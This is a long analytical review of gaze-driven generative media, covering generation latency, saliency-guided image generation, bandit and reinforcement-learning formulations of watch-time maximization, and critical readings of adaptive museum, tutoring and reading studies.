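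They began with the fastest earlier system of its kind, which took 272 milliseconds to respond, and found that denoising accounted for only 30% of that time. The decoder, which turns compressed frames into pixels, took 147 milliseconds. They replaced it with a simpler network that takes about one millisecond, did something similar for the pass that updates the memory, and made the remaining steps more efficient. The new system responds in 36 milliseconds on one B200 GPU. A version with about ten times as many parameters, which produces more realistic pictures, takes 45 milliseconds on eight B200s.

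FastFrames makes four frames at a time. At 16 frames a second, they would play for 0.25 seconds, so the commit horizon would be about 0.29 seconds. That is a fifth of Pegas's and not much longer than a typical fixation. However, FastFrames produces a picture only 480 lines high, and it runs on graphics cards far more powerful than any in a home.

It's not clear that an attention loop would gain much from this speed. Chou and colleagues had people steer a camera through a generated scene toward a target picture, once with a standard model and once with their faster version. People judged the faster version more responsive in 72% of trials, but they got no closer to the target with it. They were also pressing keys, so they knew when to expect a response. Someone who is unaware that a system is tracking their gaze doesn't know when to expect one, and would hardly notice a delay of a second or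 two.

### Generation that directs the eye

Delay matters less if the generator can determine in advance where people will look. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *GazeFusion* with a saliency map, an image whose brightness shows how strongly each spot should attract the eye. They used existing software to predict saliency maps for 282,000 photographs, then trained an add-on that lets the image generator Stable Diffusion make a picture from a caption and a map. A designer who wants people to look at the lower left makes that corner of the map bright, and the generator draws the eye there with colour, contrast, fine texture, an object or a face.

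Twenty adults looked at 150 generated pictures for five seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Fifty of the pictures were generated from captions alone, fifty from captions with boxes showing where objects should go, and fifty with GazeFusion. The correlation between the map of where viewers were meant to look and where they did look was 0.21 for captions alone, 0.47 with boxes and 0.78 for GazeFusion, where 1 would be a perfect match.

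This is good evidence that a generator can influence where people look within a picture. It doesn't show whether a generator can keep them looking at the screen, since each picture stayed up for five seconds regardless of what the viewer did. The correlations also come from the pooled gaze of twenty people, so they show control over a group's gaze more than over one person's.

GazeFusion can also steer attention away from part of an image. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a bright map with a dark oval, it drew rows of doughnuts with a gap where the oval was. When they gave it a map with one bright spot and one dimmer spot for a picture of two people talking, it drew the person at the dimmer spot out of focus, with his back to the camera. An advertiser could use this to keep small print from drawing attention away from a product.

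The control has limits. When the map did not suit the caption, the generator produced deformed bodies, including a bear cub with a badly disfigured face. Viewers may look at a deformity only because it is deformed, as with the five-legged dog. Zhang and colleagues also made short videos but did not test them on viewers. Instead, a saliency model predicted where people would look, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the intended maps, against 0.21 for videos made from captions alone. The same model had supplied the intended maps, so this result is weaker than the one from the eye-tracking study.

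*GazeGen* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor in which users choose what to change in a picture by deliberately looking at it. The software can add to, delete or replace the object they look at, or turn the still picture into a video. Users say in words what they want to put there. To move an object, they look at it and then at its new position. To restyle one, they first look at something with the right texture. The gaze model has only 281,000 parameters and adapts to a new user from five images of their eyes.

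Visitors to an artwork by the duo Varvara & Mar have less control. *Visions of Destruction* (Canet Sola and Guljajeva, 2024) describes a screen that shows an unspoiled landscape above an eye tracker that needs no calibration for each visitor. The software marks the area where the visitor's gaze lingers and has Stable Diffusion repaint it from a prompt such as "mining" or "catastrophe". It pastes only the repainted area back into the picture, because repeatedly repainting the whole image degraded it. Another model then animates the transition between the old and new pictures. If nobody looks for a few seconds, a fresh landscape appears. The installation runs on a gaming computer with a single RTX 4090 card.

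Apart from its purpose, this work is very close to a gaze-driven content loop that uses lingering as the sign of attention. It has been running in public since 2023. The artists wanted visitors to feel responsible for damage to nature and did not set out to measure whether people stayed longer. The work therefore shows that the parts of such a loop can work together on ordinary hardware, but not how well the loop holds attention.

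### Endless streams and private ones

In August 2026 the developer Pieter Levels launched Infinite Slop, a public website whose never-ending video is generated faster than it plays. Viewers direct the video by typing into a chat. The site runs on H3 Max, fal's faster version of the open model MiniMax H3. 爱范儿's *500万人围观，AI终于造出了无限泔水机* (2026), a Chinese technology report, says that Levels generated 15 seconds of video in about 9 seconds in a test, and that fal claims a 5-second clip with sound takes under 3 seconds.

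The stream is endless only because the site plays finished clips one after another. The software checks the chat messages, queues them for a vote, expands the winner into a full prompt and adds the finished clip to a buffer. A message can change only later clips, not the one that is playing. Characters' faces and clothes drift between clips, and at one point viewers' jokes about bananas had filled unrelated scenes with bananas.

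If clips last 15 seconds and take 9 seconds to make, gaze readings from the first 6 seconds of a clip could shape the next one, as long as no other clip is waiting in the buffer. With 5-second clips that take 3 seconds to make, only readings from the first 2 seconds could shape the next clip.

Cost is a bigger obstacle than speed. At fal's list price of $0.08 per second of video, 爱范儿 calculates that a nonstop channel would cost about $207,000 a month, or $288 an hour. With 1,000 people watching, roughly the peak on the first day, that is 29 cents per viewer per hour. A stream that follows one person's eyes has only one viewer, so it would cost the full $288 per viewer per hour.

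Runway's product shows how much hardware a private stream needs when engineers design for it. *Runway Characters* (2026), an engineering paper, describes a model with about 57 billion parameters that makes four frames every 166.7 milliseconds. One conversation occupies four H100 cards, down from eight originally, according to 凤凰网科技's *Runway突破实时视频生成瓶颈* (2026). The same report explains that the cost is hard to spread across users because adding a second video session nearly doubles the computing time, whereas a chatbot can answer many people at once on the same cards. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per card, the hardware for one conversation would cost $12 an hour. This is far below the list price for Infinite Slop's clips, but almost certainly far more than an ordinary video feed earns from an hour of one person's attention. The gap may narrow, since Runway has already halved the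 hardware it needs.

### Within a second, within ten, and between clips

A loop's response time also depends on how long the program takes to determine what the eyes are doing. A blink briefly looks like a glance away, so a program might wait half a second to rule out a blink before responding. Adding the 1.1 seconds from the Pegas schedule brings the total to 1.6 seconds. With FastFrames, the average would be about 0.7 seconds.

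Within a second, software can sharpen or blur part of the picture, change the volume or brightness, play a prepared sound, or replace words the reader has not reached. On the best hardware, it can also start a camera movement or a new action. For someone who has already looked away, the sound probably matters most, since he won't see the picture. If a recording of the pan's crash is ready, the software can play it without using a generator.

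Ten seconds is enough for most of what happened in the cookery programme. A dog can wake and cross the room, the weather can turn, the cook can speed up, and a character can stop talking about risotto and ask the viewer a question. That is also enough time to tell which of two objects the viewer looks at longer. More abrupt changes are harder because the generator's memory still contains the old scene for about five seconds after a new instruction. A sudden move from the kitchen to a beach is likely to produce a blend of the two unless the software clears the memory first.

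New settings, new casts and hard cuts therefore belong mostly between clips, as do changes that have to pass a safety check before anyone sees them. A company could hide even this delay by preparing several possible next clips and choosing one at the last moment based on the viewer's gaze. The choice would take almost no time, but generating three clips would cost three times as much as generating one, and the viewer would see only one of them.

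## How a system learns what holds a viewer

A program that has prepared three possible next clips needs a rule for choosing one. Unlike the cookery programme, which uses a fixed rule, a learning system starts with a rough rule and adjusts it according to how the viewer's gaze responds.

### The problem as a formula

Divide the viewing into steps of one second. At step t, the screen shows content c(t), the tracker measures gaze g(t), and the software turns the latest readings into an attention estimate a(t). A rule, which researchers call a policy, then picks the next content from the record so far:

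a(t) = estimate(g(t), g(t−1), …)
c(t+1) = policy(c(1), a(1), …, c(t), a(t))

The reward r(t) could be the attention estimate itself, or simply 1 for each second the viewer watches and 0 for each second he doesn't. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + γ³·r(4) + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to future rewards. If γ is 0.9, a second of watching ten seconds from now counts about a third as much as a second of watching now, and one a minute away counts for almost nothing. If γ is 0.9999, a second of watching an hour away keeps 70% of its value. Designers can therefore tune a system with the same camera and generator to the next few seconds or to the whole evening. The formula includes the viewer's benefit only if the designers put it into the reward.

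### Bandits and reinforcement learning

The simplest learning methods are called bandits, after the slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to spend some coins to find out which pays best, and loses money on the poor ones. Bandit methods balance trying options against favouring the ones that have worked. In Thompson sampling, one such method, the software keeps a range of plausible results for each option, draws a number at random from each range, and picks the option with the best draw. It sometimes picks options it has hardly tried, because their ranges are wide, but almost never picks those with a long record of poor results.

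A basic bandit credits each choice only with its immediate result, while reinforcement learning also counts the choice's effect on later steps. Suppose a crashing pan always brings the man's eyes back, but each crash annoys him a little more, and after the fifth he turns off the tablet. A bandit rewarded for returning gaze would keep using the crash. A reinforcement learner with enough records of such evenings could learn to stop before the fifth. It needs far more data than the bandit, because any of hundreds of earlier choices might have caused him to turn off the tablet.

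### Six hours for one comparison

Even a simple comparison takes longer than one might expect. Suppose viewers look away at a rate of 2% a second under slow editing and 1.5% a second under fast editing. They would last 50 seconds on average under the slow style and 67 under the fast one, which is a difference worth having. But people look away at unpredictable moments, so a short test can easily favour the wrong style. The number of look-aways needed for each style is roughly

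n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln(2 / 1.5))² ≈ 190

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the styles are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Collecting 190 look-aways takes about 2.6 hours at the higher rate and 3.5 hours at the lower one, so one comparison needs roughly six hours of one person's viewing. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula assumes that look-aways are independent, and a tired viewer's are not. Larger effects take much less time to detect. If fast editing halved the rate to 1%, 33 look-aways per style would be enough, and the test would take under an hour and a half.

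A company needs less proof than a scientist, though, because if it is wrong about editing, it loses only a few seconds of watch time. Suppose it splits one hour evenly between the two styles and records 36 look-aways under slow editing and 27 under fast, exactly as the rates predict. Thompson sampling would then choose fast editing about 87% of the time, so the software would be exploiting the difference long before there was enough evidence to publish it.

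Pooling data across viewers shortens the test further. A thousand viewers watching for 22 seconds each could supply six hours of viewing. This would show which style works better on average. The software could start from that average for each new viewer and correct it as that viewer's own data came in.

Finer gaze signals also help. A viewer's eyes may move from the cook to the edge of the picture ten times as often as they leave the screen. If editing changes the rate of these smaller lapses in the same proportion, at 20% and 15% a second, the six hours shrink to 37 minutes for one viewer. That proportion may not hold, because fast cuts may make the eyes jump around the picture more even while they keep people watching.

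But testing takes longer when there are more options. Testing twenty styles to the same standard would take more than 50 hours of viewing. A simulated viewer, like the gaze model used in place of people in the Pegas tests, could rule out most of the twenty before a real person saw any of them.

### MindPilot and the viewer as a black box

Generated media has too many options for a system to test one by one. With a neural network, engineers avoid this by calculating a gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each input would change the output. They can't do this with a person. Software can show a viewer a picture and record the response, but nobody has an equation for how the response would have differed if a dog in the picture had been slightly larger.

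Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, worked on this problem using EEG instead of gaze. They looked for the picture u that maximizes

similarity( f(g(u)), target )

Here g turns a picture into a brain response, f summarizes the response as a list of numbers, and the target is the list the researchers want to produce. They could use a real person as g, or a network trained to imitate one.

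One version of MindPilot searches a fixed pool of 600 pictures, starting with ten chosen at random. After each round, it raises the scores of the pictures that got the best responses and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar pictures. It then draws the next batch at random, with better odds for pictures with higher scores. The method resembles a bandit algorithm, except that a good response to one picture of a dog also improves the odds of every other dog picture in the pool.

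The other version generates new pictures with the help of a surrogate model, a formula that stands in for the viewer and does have a gradient. MindPilot uses a Gaussian process, which predicts the score of an untested picture from the scores of tested ones:

predicted score(z) = k(z, Z) × (K + λI)⁻¹ × s

The list z describes the new picture in 1,024 numbers, Z holds the descriptions of the pictures already tested, and s holds their scores. The terms k and K measure how similar the pictures are, so that pictures more like the new one count for more, and λ allows for noise in the EEG. The software calculates which small change to z would improve the predicted score, and an image generator draws a picture from the changed description. The software then adds the viewer's response to the record. MindPilot also combines the descriptions of two successful pictures and adds unused pictures so that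 the search doesn't get stuck.

Most of the published results come from networks used in place of people. Li and colleagues trained these networks on EEG recordings from ten people, and the best one's predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with real responses. Noise in the recordings would limit even a very good model to a correlation of about 0.39, by the lower of the usual estimates. In the tests with these networks, average similarity to the target was 0.60 for random pictures, 0.74 after the first round and 0.85 in the best round. The 0.85 is somewhat inflated, because the best of several noisy rounds will look good partly by luck.

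The comparison with other methods is closer. After 200 samples, MindPilot scored 0.538, a standard black-box optimizer scored 0.524, and three reinforcement learning methods scored between 0.510 and 0.519. MindPilot took 74 seconds of computing time, while the reinforcement learning methods took over 21 minutes. However, one reinforcement learning method scored 0.550 after only 50 samples, higher than MindPilot scored at any sample size, so the ranking is not settled.

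Ten people took part in the live tests. In one, each person memorized a picture for a minute, then viewed a series of others for five seconds each while their EEG guided which pictures came next. Their ratings of how closely the pictures matched the memorized one rose over ten rounds. Li and colleagues excluded four of the ten from the analysis comparing ratings with EEG scores, citing poor recordings, and the study materials give no numerical threshold for exclusion. The other test aimed to make people feel better and used their ratings, not EEG, as feedback. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from sad to happy.

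The emotion test is more relevant to a gaze-driven content loop, because it suggests that the method can work with any number a viewer produces, including dwell time. At five seconds a picture, 200 samples would take about 17 minutes, and many people spend that long on a video app in one sitting. But MindPilot's volunteers were told to look at every picture, so the study can't show whether the method would keep anyone from looking away.

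### Gaze as a training signal

Gaze can also influence a model before it reaches any user. Developers commonly train a chatbot with the help of a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number r, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The chatbot then learns to write answers that earn high numbers.

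In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) introduced GazeReward, which adds eye-movement data to the reward model's input, including how long readers spend on each word. On one test set, this raised accuracy at predicting human choices from about 66% to between 68% and 72%, depending on the model and the gaze features. On a harder set, where reward models without gaze data did little better than guessing, accuracy rose from about 54% to as much as 62%. The test sets were small, at 416 and 364 pairs.

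Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, improved on this by accounting for the words readers take in next to the one they fixate. They spread each word's reading time over its neighbours, by a distance learned in training. Placing the gaze data alongside the text raised accuracy from 68–69% to about 75%, while adding it directly to the text's internal representation raised accuracy by only about two points. In most settings the spread reached further to the right than to the left, as it does in people reading English.

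Neither study tracked anyone's eyes. Separate models predicted the reading times from the same text that the reward model received, so the data held no information about the people who had made the choices. The predictions probably add a general hint about which words slow readers down. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues left for later work whether a better reward model leads to a better chatbot.

Both reward models are meant to predict which answer people prefer, not to hold attention. But a company could train the same kind of network to predict how long people will look at something, and a generator could then learn to produce media that the network scores highly.

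### Simulated viewers

GazeReward's predicted reading times come from a simple kind of simulated viewer, mainly to keep costs down. Training on real gaze takes large volumes of data and specialized equipment, according to OwnYourAI's *Organic vs. Synthetic Attention*, a summary of a 2026 study of generated eye movements in recommender systems.

Advertising researchers have built a simulated viewer for video. Ye and Wedel (2026), in *ViASNet*, used recordings of about 20 people watching each of 151 Dutch television advertisements to train a network that predicts where viewers will look in every frame. They then calculate the entropy of each predicted map:

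H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of gaze that falls on each part of the picture. If the gaze is spread evenly over 4 parts, H is 2; if it is spread over 64, H is 6. A high value means that viewers are looking all over the place, and Ye and Wedel treat it as a sign that the scene fails to engage them. They base this on earlier eye-tracking studies in which people were more likely to skip advertisements that scattered viewers' gaze.

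Low gaze entropy is a reasonable diagnostic for an editor, but a generator rewarded for it could easily score well with worthless output. A white dot on a black screen would produce very low entropy, but nobody would watch it for long.

Other simulated viewers imitate one particular person. *Through Their Eyes* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 83 people choosing a film from a grid of fifteen posters. In more than 90% of 575 choices, the person clicked one of the two posters they had looked at longest. The researchers kept an existing image-and-text model unchanged and trained a short personal prefix for each user, which shifts the model's internal attention toward the posters that user tends to look at. In the best case, accuracy in predicting the clicked poster rose from 10.5% to 21.1%, or from 8 to 16 of 76 test choices, where guessing would get about 5. The model was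 therefore still wrong about four times out of five. Without the personal part of the prefix, or without the gaze training, accuracy fell to about 9%, so both seem to matter.

Personal gaze patterns last long enough to be worth learning. Dartmouth's *Your Gaze Has a Signature* (2026) describes an experiment in which half the participants came back after a week to look at new scenes. Models built from their earlier eye movements still predicted what would draw their attention. The best predictions relied more on what objects mean than on how they look, so someone drawn to a keyboard might also be drawn to a notepad. A system that learned a viewer's patterns from one programme could apply them to the next.

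It is less clear how well simulated viewers work for generated video. In *Limits of Visual Saliency Models for AI-Generated Videos*, 13 people watched 72 generated clips with various flaws, and each person's gaze predicted well where the others looked. The viewers therefore shared a pattern that a model could predict, but a model trained on television advertisements may not have captured it.

A more serious weakness is that saliency models do not predict how long people look, which a loop that rewards dwell time needs to predict above all. Sirotkina compared six of these models with recordings of 27,384 people. The models predicted where people looked about equally well for different groups, but the length of each look, which they did not predict, differed between groups by up to 36%. Small children differed from young adults in both where they looked and for how long. Museum visitors aged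 3 to 6 spent 6% of their looking time on text, compared with 22% for young adults, while the models assigned it 14% for everyone. On news photographs viewed at home, a blank map that favoured the middle of the picture beat all six models on the basic measure of accuracy.

Simulated viewers also remove the need to track each user's eyes. A company could record the eye movements of a few hundred volunteers in a laboratory, build a simulated viewer from the recordings, and tune a generator against it millions of times. The finished generator would run on a phone with no eye tracker or camera access. It couldn't respond to an individual user's gaze, but its videos would contain whatever held the volunteers' gaze, or whatever the simulation wrongly predicted would hold it.

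### Watching more and gaining less

A perfect simulation of viewing time would still be a poor guide to what is good for the viewer. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can be true even if a platform's only aim is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

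Their model splits the viewer into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and each item appeals to it with probability p. When one does, the viewer goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise System 2, which looks ahead, decides whether to stay. System 2 gains an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each item. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the viewer could have been doing. On average, these rules give

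items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the viewer wanted, and the second covers the extra ones that System 1 keeps him watching. With illustrative values of v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the results are:

| Pull on System 1 (p) | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
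| 0.9 | 0 (19 if he opens the app) | 0 (−4 if he opens the app) |

As p rises, viewing time increases and the benefit falls. Above about 0.83, System 2 expects to lose by opening the app and stays away. A platform that raised p in small steps would see viewing time rise with every test until users suddenly quit, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

Viewing time alone doesn't reveal the problem, because longer viewing can be a good or bad sign depending on the kind of content that produced it. If p stays at 0 and the content remains rewarding for longer, with q at about 0.93, the viewer also watches 14 items, but his net benefit is 7 instead of 1.

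Gaze probably makes this worse. The eye jumps to a moving object or a face before the viewer can deliberate, so dwell time is likely to reflect System 1 more than a click does, and a loop that maximizes it would tend to raise p. This is an inference from the model, which doesn't include eye movements. People could also dispute two of the model's assumptions. One is that the patient self's wishes are the real ones, though someone may sincerely enjoy an evening of nonsense. The other is that System 2 has accurate foresight. A viewer without it wouldn't quit at p = 0.9 and would go on losing 4 every evening.

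*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed of the newest posts. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose. This is only indirect evidence about a generator guided by gaze, because the study looked at posts written by people and its finding about preference applies to political posts. But it shows that a system can learn well what people respond to and still choose things they say they don't want.

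When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry and partisan, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

### Changing the viewer's habits

So far the viewer's tastes have stayed fixed while the system learned them. A system that counts rewards far into the future could also gain by changing them. Suppose that with self-contained episodes the man watches for 60 minutes an evening, week after week. With cliffhangers he watches for 50 minutes an evening in the first week, but this grows by five minutes a week until it levels off at 90. The self-contained episodes produce more total viewing over four weeks, so a system with a one-month horizon would choose them. The cliffhangers draw level after five weeks and are far ahead after a year, so a system with a one-year horizon would choose those instead. The change in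 the man's habits follows from the reward and the discount factor, so no designer has to intend it.

The argument's arithmetic is sound, but there are good reasons to doubt how often it applies, one of which is the amount of data needed. Suppose a certain kind of ending raises the chance that the man returns the next evening from 50% to 55%. Each evening provides only one yes or no, so the test that took six hours for editing styles would take about 1,560 evenings for each kind of ending, or more than eight years in total. No system could learn this from one viewer. A platform with ten thousand viewers could learn it in a day or two, and it wouldn't need reinforcement learning. An ordinary experiment that runs for months and keeps the version with the most viewing would also select for habit formation.

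Another objection is that all media change people's tastes. Someone who watches a lot of opera may come to love it, and few would call that manipulation. It is hard to say what the man's tastes would have been without the system, and harder to say which changes are bad for him. Perhaps the best test is whether he would have agreed to the change beforehand, but viewing data can't show whether he would have.

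A long horizon can also protect the viewer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that looks only at tonight's session gains by raising p, while one that counts next month's visits would learn that users quit when p gets too high. A far-sighted system therefore has a reason to hold back if people who have watched more than they wanted mostly leave, but a reason to encourage a habit if they mostly form one. MindPilot's live tests lasted only ten rounds of pictures, which is much too short to show which response is more common.

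## Experiments that adapted content to a viewer's attention

*Adaptive Virtual Reality Museum* (Damouni, Tanus and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of whether such a loop makes people stay longer. In its virtual museum, a language model rewrote exhibit labels according to a live engagement score. Visitors who got the rewritten labels stayed about twice as long as visitors who got fixed ones. Most other teams that have adapted content to attention wanted to improve learning or training, and gave people a task to finish.

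### A museum that rewrote its labels

The museum was a reconstruction of the Berat Ethnographic Museum in Albania, which visitors explored on a Meta Quest 3 headset. They could wander freely, read labels and collect up to 18 cards. The 16 participants were aged 13 to 34, and all but one were male. For eight of them, the software estimated engagement from their movements and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to generate labels to match. The other eight saw fixed labels of medium length.

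The score was a weighted sum:

engagement = 0.75 × physical + 0.25 × reading
physical = 0.35 × head + 0.30 × gaze + 0.35 × walking

Each term runs from 0 to 1. The head term is high when the head turns more slowly than 30° a second, the gaze term when the visitor faces one object for at least a second, and the walking term when the visitor moves no faster than 1.2 metres a second. The reading term is 1 if the visitor has dwelt on a text for more than two seconds and 0 otherwise. The software then smooths the result by moving the old score 35% of the way toward the new raw score, so a score of 0.4 followed by a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.575. It caps the rating at neutral for anyone walking faster than 1.2 metres a second and treats anyone moving faster than 2 metres a second as disengaged.

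A disengaged visitor got two or three bullet points of under ten words each, while a highly engaged one got a scholarly text with anecdotes. This is closer to positive feedback than negative, in the terms Pope and colleagues used for their cockpit experiments, because visitors who seemed more engaged got more to read.

The Quest 3 has no eye-tracking cameras, so the software used head direction as a substitute for gaze direction. Head direction makes up only 22.5% of the score (0.75 × 0.30), although the reading term presumably depends on it too. A visitor standing still in front of a cabinet would score about 0.75 before reading anything, whether he was interested in it or thinking about something else.

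These were the main results, where p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the labels had no effect:

| Average per visitor | Adaptive labels | Fixed labels | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session length | 889 s | 451 s | 0.003 |
| Reading time | 473 s | 164 s | 0.015 |
| Reading events | 67 | 50 | 0.050 |
| Words shown | 1,516 | 745 | 0.007 |
| Motivation to read (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.25 | 0.083 |
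| Cards collected | 8.6 | 4.8 | 0.140 |

The reported session lengths are inconsistent. Damouni and colleagues describe sessions of up to 15 minutes (900 seconds). If nobody stayed longer, the average of 889 seconds would mean that almost everyone stayed to the end, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, could be at most about 104 seconds, but the published figure is 422. The published effect size of 1.38 standard deviations comes out right only with 422, so the figure isn't a misprint in one table. For the average and the spread both to be correct, at least one visitor must have stayed for more than 17 and a half minutes. Perhaps nobody enforced the limit, or perhaps the clock kept running after some visitors had finished. Either way, it is unclear what the 889 seconds measure.

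A bigger problem is that longer labels take longer to read. Reading time accounts for 309 of the 438 extra seconds. Visitors with adaptive labels saw about 23 words per reading event, compared with 15 for other visitors, so more than half of the increase in words came from longer texts and the rest from more frequent reading. Damouni and colleagues acknowledge that their system influenced the number of words shown, but the same objection applies to reading time and session length.

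Longer labels also raise the score by keeping the visitor's head pointed at text, and the higher score then keeps the labels long. Adaptive visitors spent 24% of their time "highly engaged", compared with 14% in the other group, but this comparison is therefore partly circular. It is also unclear how the 14% was measured, since the fixed-label version supposedly ran without any behavioural sensing.

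The groups were small enough for chance to affect the results considerably. Half of the adaptive group played video games at least weekly, compared with one person in eight in the other group, and people who play games may well stay longer in a virtual world that has cards to collect. A 95% confidence interval for the extra time, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 1 to 13 minutes. Testing six outcomes also made a chance finding more likely. After a standard correction for this, only session length and words shown remain statistically significant.

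The study lacked a comparison group whose labels varied according to someone else's behaviour. Each visitor in that group would have seen the sequence of long and short labels triggered by a visitor with adaptive labels. If the visitors with adaptive labels had still stayed longer, the software's reading of each person would explain the difference. Without that comparison, they may have stayed longer simply because they had more to read. The study also did not test what visitors in either of its groups remembered.

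### A longer session without gaze control

A study set in a virtual pizza kitchen suggests that extra material could account for much of the museum's gain. *Adaptive Gen-AI Guidance in Virtual Reality* (Lau, Sen and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 54 people, 18 each, to three versions of an AI tutor that taught traditional Neapolitan pizza-making. One version followed a fixed script. Another adapted its narration to the toppings the learner picked, and the most adaptive version also took account of the learner's age, cooking experience and cultural background.

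The headset recorded gaze 200 times a second, but the tutor did not use gaze to adapt its narration. The researchers used the recordings only afterwards, to see how much people had looked at the tutor. Even so, average sessions lasted 508 seconds when the tutor adapted to toppings and 492 seconds when it also adapted to the person, compared with 300 seconds for the fixed script. These are increases of 69% and 64%, compared with 97% in the museum.

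These figures don't measure how long people wanted to stay, because everyone went through the same stages and finished when the pizza was done. GPT-4's delay of two to five seconds per reply also added time, but it probably doesn't account for all of the extra 208 seconds, since that would take at least 40 replies. The adaptive tutor most likely talked more too. Some participants complained that its interruptions left them too little time for the posters on the wall.

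Lau and colleagues conclude that moderate adaptation works best. People with the topping-based tutor spent a median of 14.5% of the session looking at it, compared with 7.2% for the fixed script and 9.5% for the most adaptive version. However, the two adaptive versions did not differ significantly in session length, looking time or head movement. The data fit the simpler conclusion that adding personal details to the narration made no detectable difference.

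### Summaries for readers who lose interest

*Gaze-Driven Adaptive Learning System With ChatGPT-Generated Summaries* (Santhosh, Dengel and Ishimaru, 2024), from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), used a real eye tracker to support learning. Twenty-two university students each read ten documents. For half of the students, a neural network used fixations and pupil size to classify engagement as high or low every five seconds. When engagement was low, a short ChatGPT summary appeared beside the paragraph the student was reading. Besides the summaries, these students had a dashboard showing their current engagement level. The other half had neither.

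The students with summaries rated their engagement and comprehension higher (p = 0.0021 and p = 0.0018). They also got more perfect scores on the four-question quiz that followed each document. The quizzes are the better measure of learning, but Santhosh and colleagues give no significance test for the quiz scores.

The p-values for the ratings are almost certainly too small. They match an analysis that treats all 220 ratings as independent, but 22 students gave ten ratings each, and a student who rates one document highly will probably rate the next one highly too. If lasting differences between students made up 30% of the variation in ratings, the test statistic for engagement would fall from 3.12 to about 1.6, which is not significant. The statistic for confidence in the quiz answers would fall from 8.22 to about 4.3, which is still clearly significant.

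The design also can't show that gaze mattered, because summaries of difficult paragraphs might raise quiz scores even if they appeared at random or were always there. The detector does seem to have picked up some sign of low engagement, since students got the most summaries on the documents they rated least engaging. But the two groups' eye movements did not differ significantly.

*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes a better test of gaze data, because all 36 participants received an AI assistant's analysis both with and without that data. They rated the gaze-based analysis 5.50 for accuracy on average, compared with 4.31 for the other, and the gap was wider for how personal it felt. When they compared two summaries side by side, 23 preferred the one based on eye tracking and 13 preferred the one based on text alone. A split at least that uneven would occur about 13% of the time if people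 chose at random. On difficult paragraphs, the advantage in rated accuracy disappeared, probably because both versions identified the same obvious problems. The ratings reflect how accurate the feedback seemed and don't measure how much participants learned.

*GazeSummary* (2026) tested only ten people, who read each passage for three minutes before receiving a summary. They found summaries based on their gaze more helpful than summaries based on the text alone, and easier to get than ones they had to request by typing. The system used gaze to infer what readers already wanted, and there was a correct answer to infer because the researchers had told them in advance which topic to look for.

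### Tutors that react to wandering attention

Researchers were building tutoring software that reacts to gaze years before language models could write its responses. In *Gaze tutor* (2012), D'Mello, Olney and colleagues had an animated tutor teach 48 students four biology topics. In the gaze-reactive version, the tutor told students to look back at it when their attention strayed. Students did look back, and they learned more, as measured by questions that required deep reasoning. The effect on overall learning depended on their scholastic aptitude.

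In the same experiment, the tutor could redirect students' gaze, but reacting to gaze had minimal impact on their motivation and on how engaged they said they felt. The second finding matters more for a content loop because software that measured only gaze would have recorded a success.

Other systems were designed to detect mind wandering. D'Mello, Mills and colleagues, in *Zone Out No More*, built software that monitored readers' eyes during instructional texts and asked a question when their thoughts seemed to have drifted. Mills, Gregg and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Mind reader*, developed a reading interface on the same principle and examined longer-term comprehension. They concluded that intervening at critical moments of mind wandering can improve both comprehension and long-term retention.

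The reader's answer to a question shows whether he was following. If the detector raises a false alarm, the reader answers correctly and loses only a few seconds. Entertainment loops usually have no such check. When a viewer looks up at the sound of a crashing pan, the software has no way to determine whether he had lost interest in the cookery or was quietly enjoying it.

Hutt, Krasich and colleagues used a mind-wandering detector in real classrooms, with eye trackers that anyone can buy. Students and teachers helped design the responses to mind-wandering, which included addressing students by name and repeating material. Both would be easy to copy in entertainment, where a generated character could say the viewer's name.

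In educational experiments, taking longer often counts as a drawback. In *Gaze-Driven Adaptive Interventions for Magazine-Style Narrative Visualizations* (2019), 63 people read 14 illustrated articles on a screen that reacted to their gaze. The researchers judged performance on speed as well as accuracy, and the three best performers won $50 each. An intervention that doubled people's reading time would have hurt their chances of a prize, whereas doubling the time people spent was the main evidence of success in the museum.

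### Difficulty set by the eyes and body

The most careful live test of an attention-related estimate comes from cognitive training. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (Szczepaniak, Harvey and Deligianni, 2025) used a virtual reality game in which players hit blue and yellow cubes with a pointer of the matching colour. Shorter intervals between cubes made the game harder. In some rounds, players also had to add up numbers they heard.

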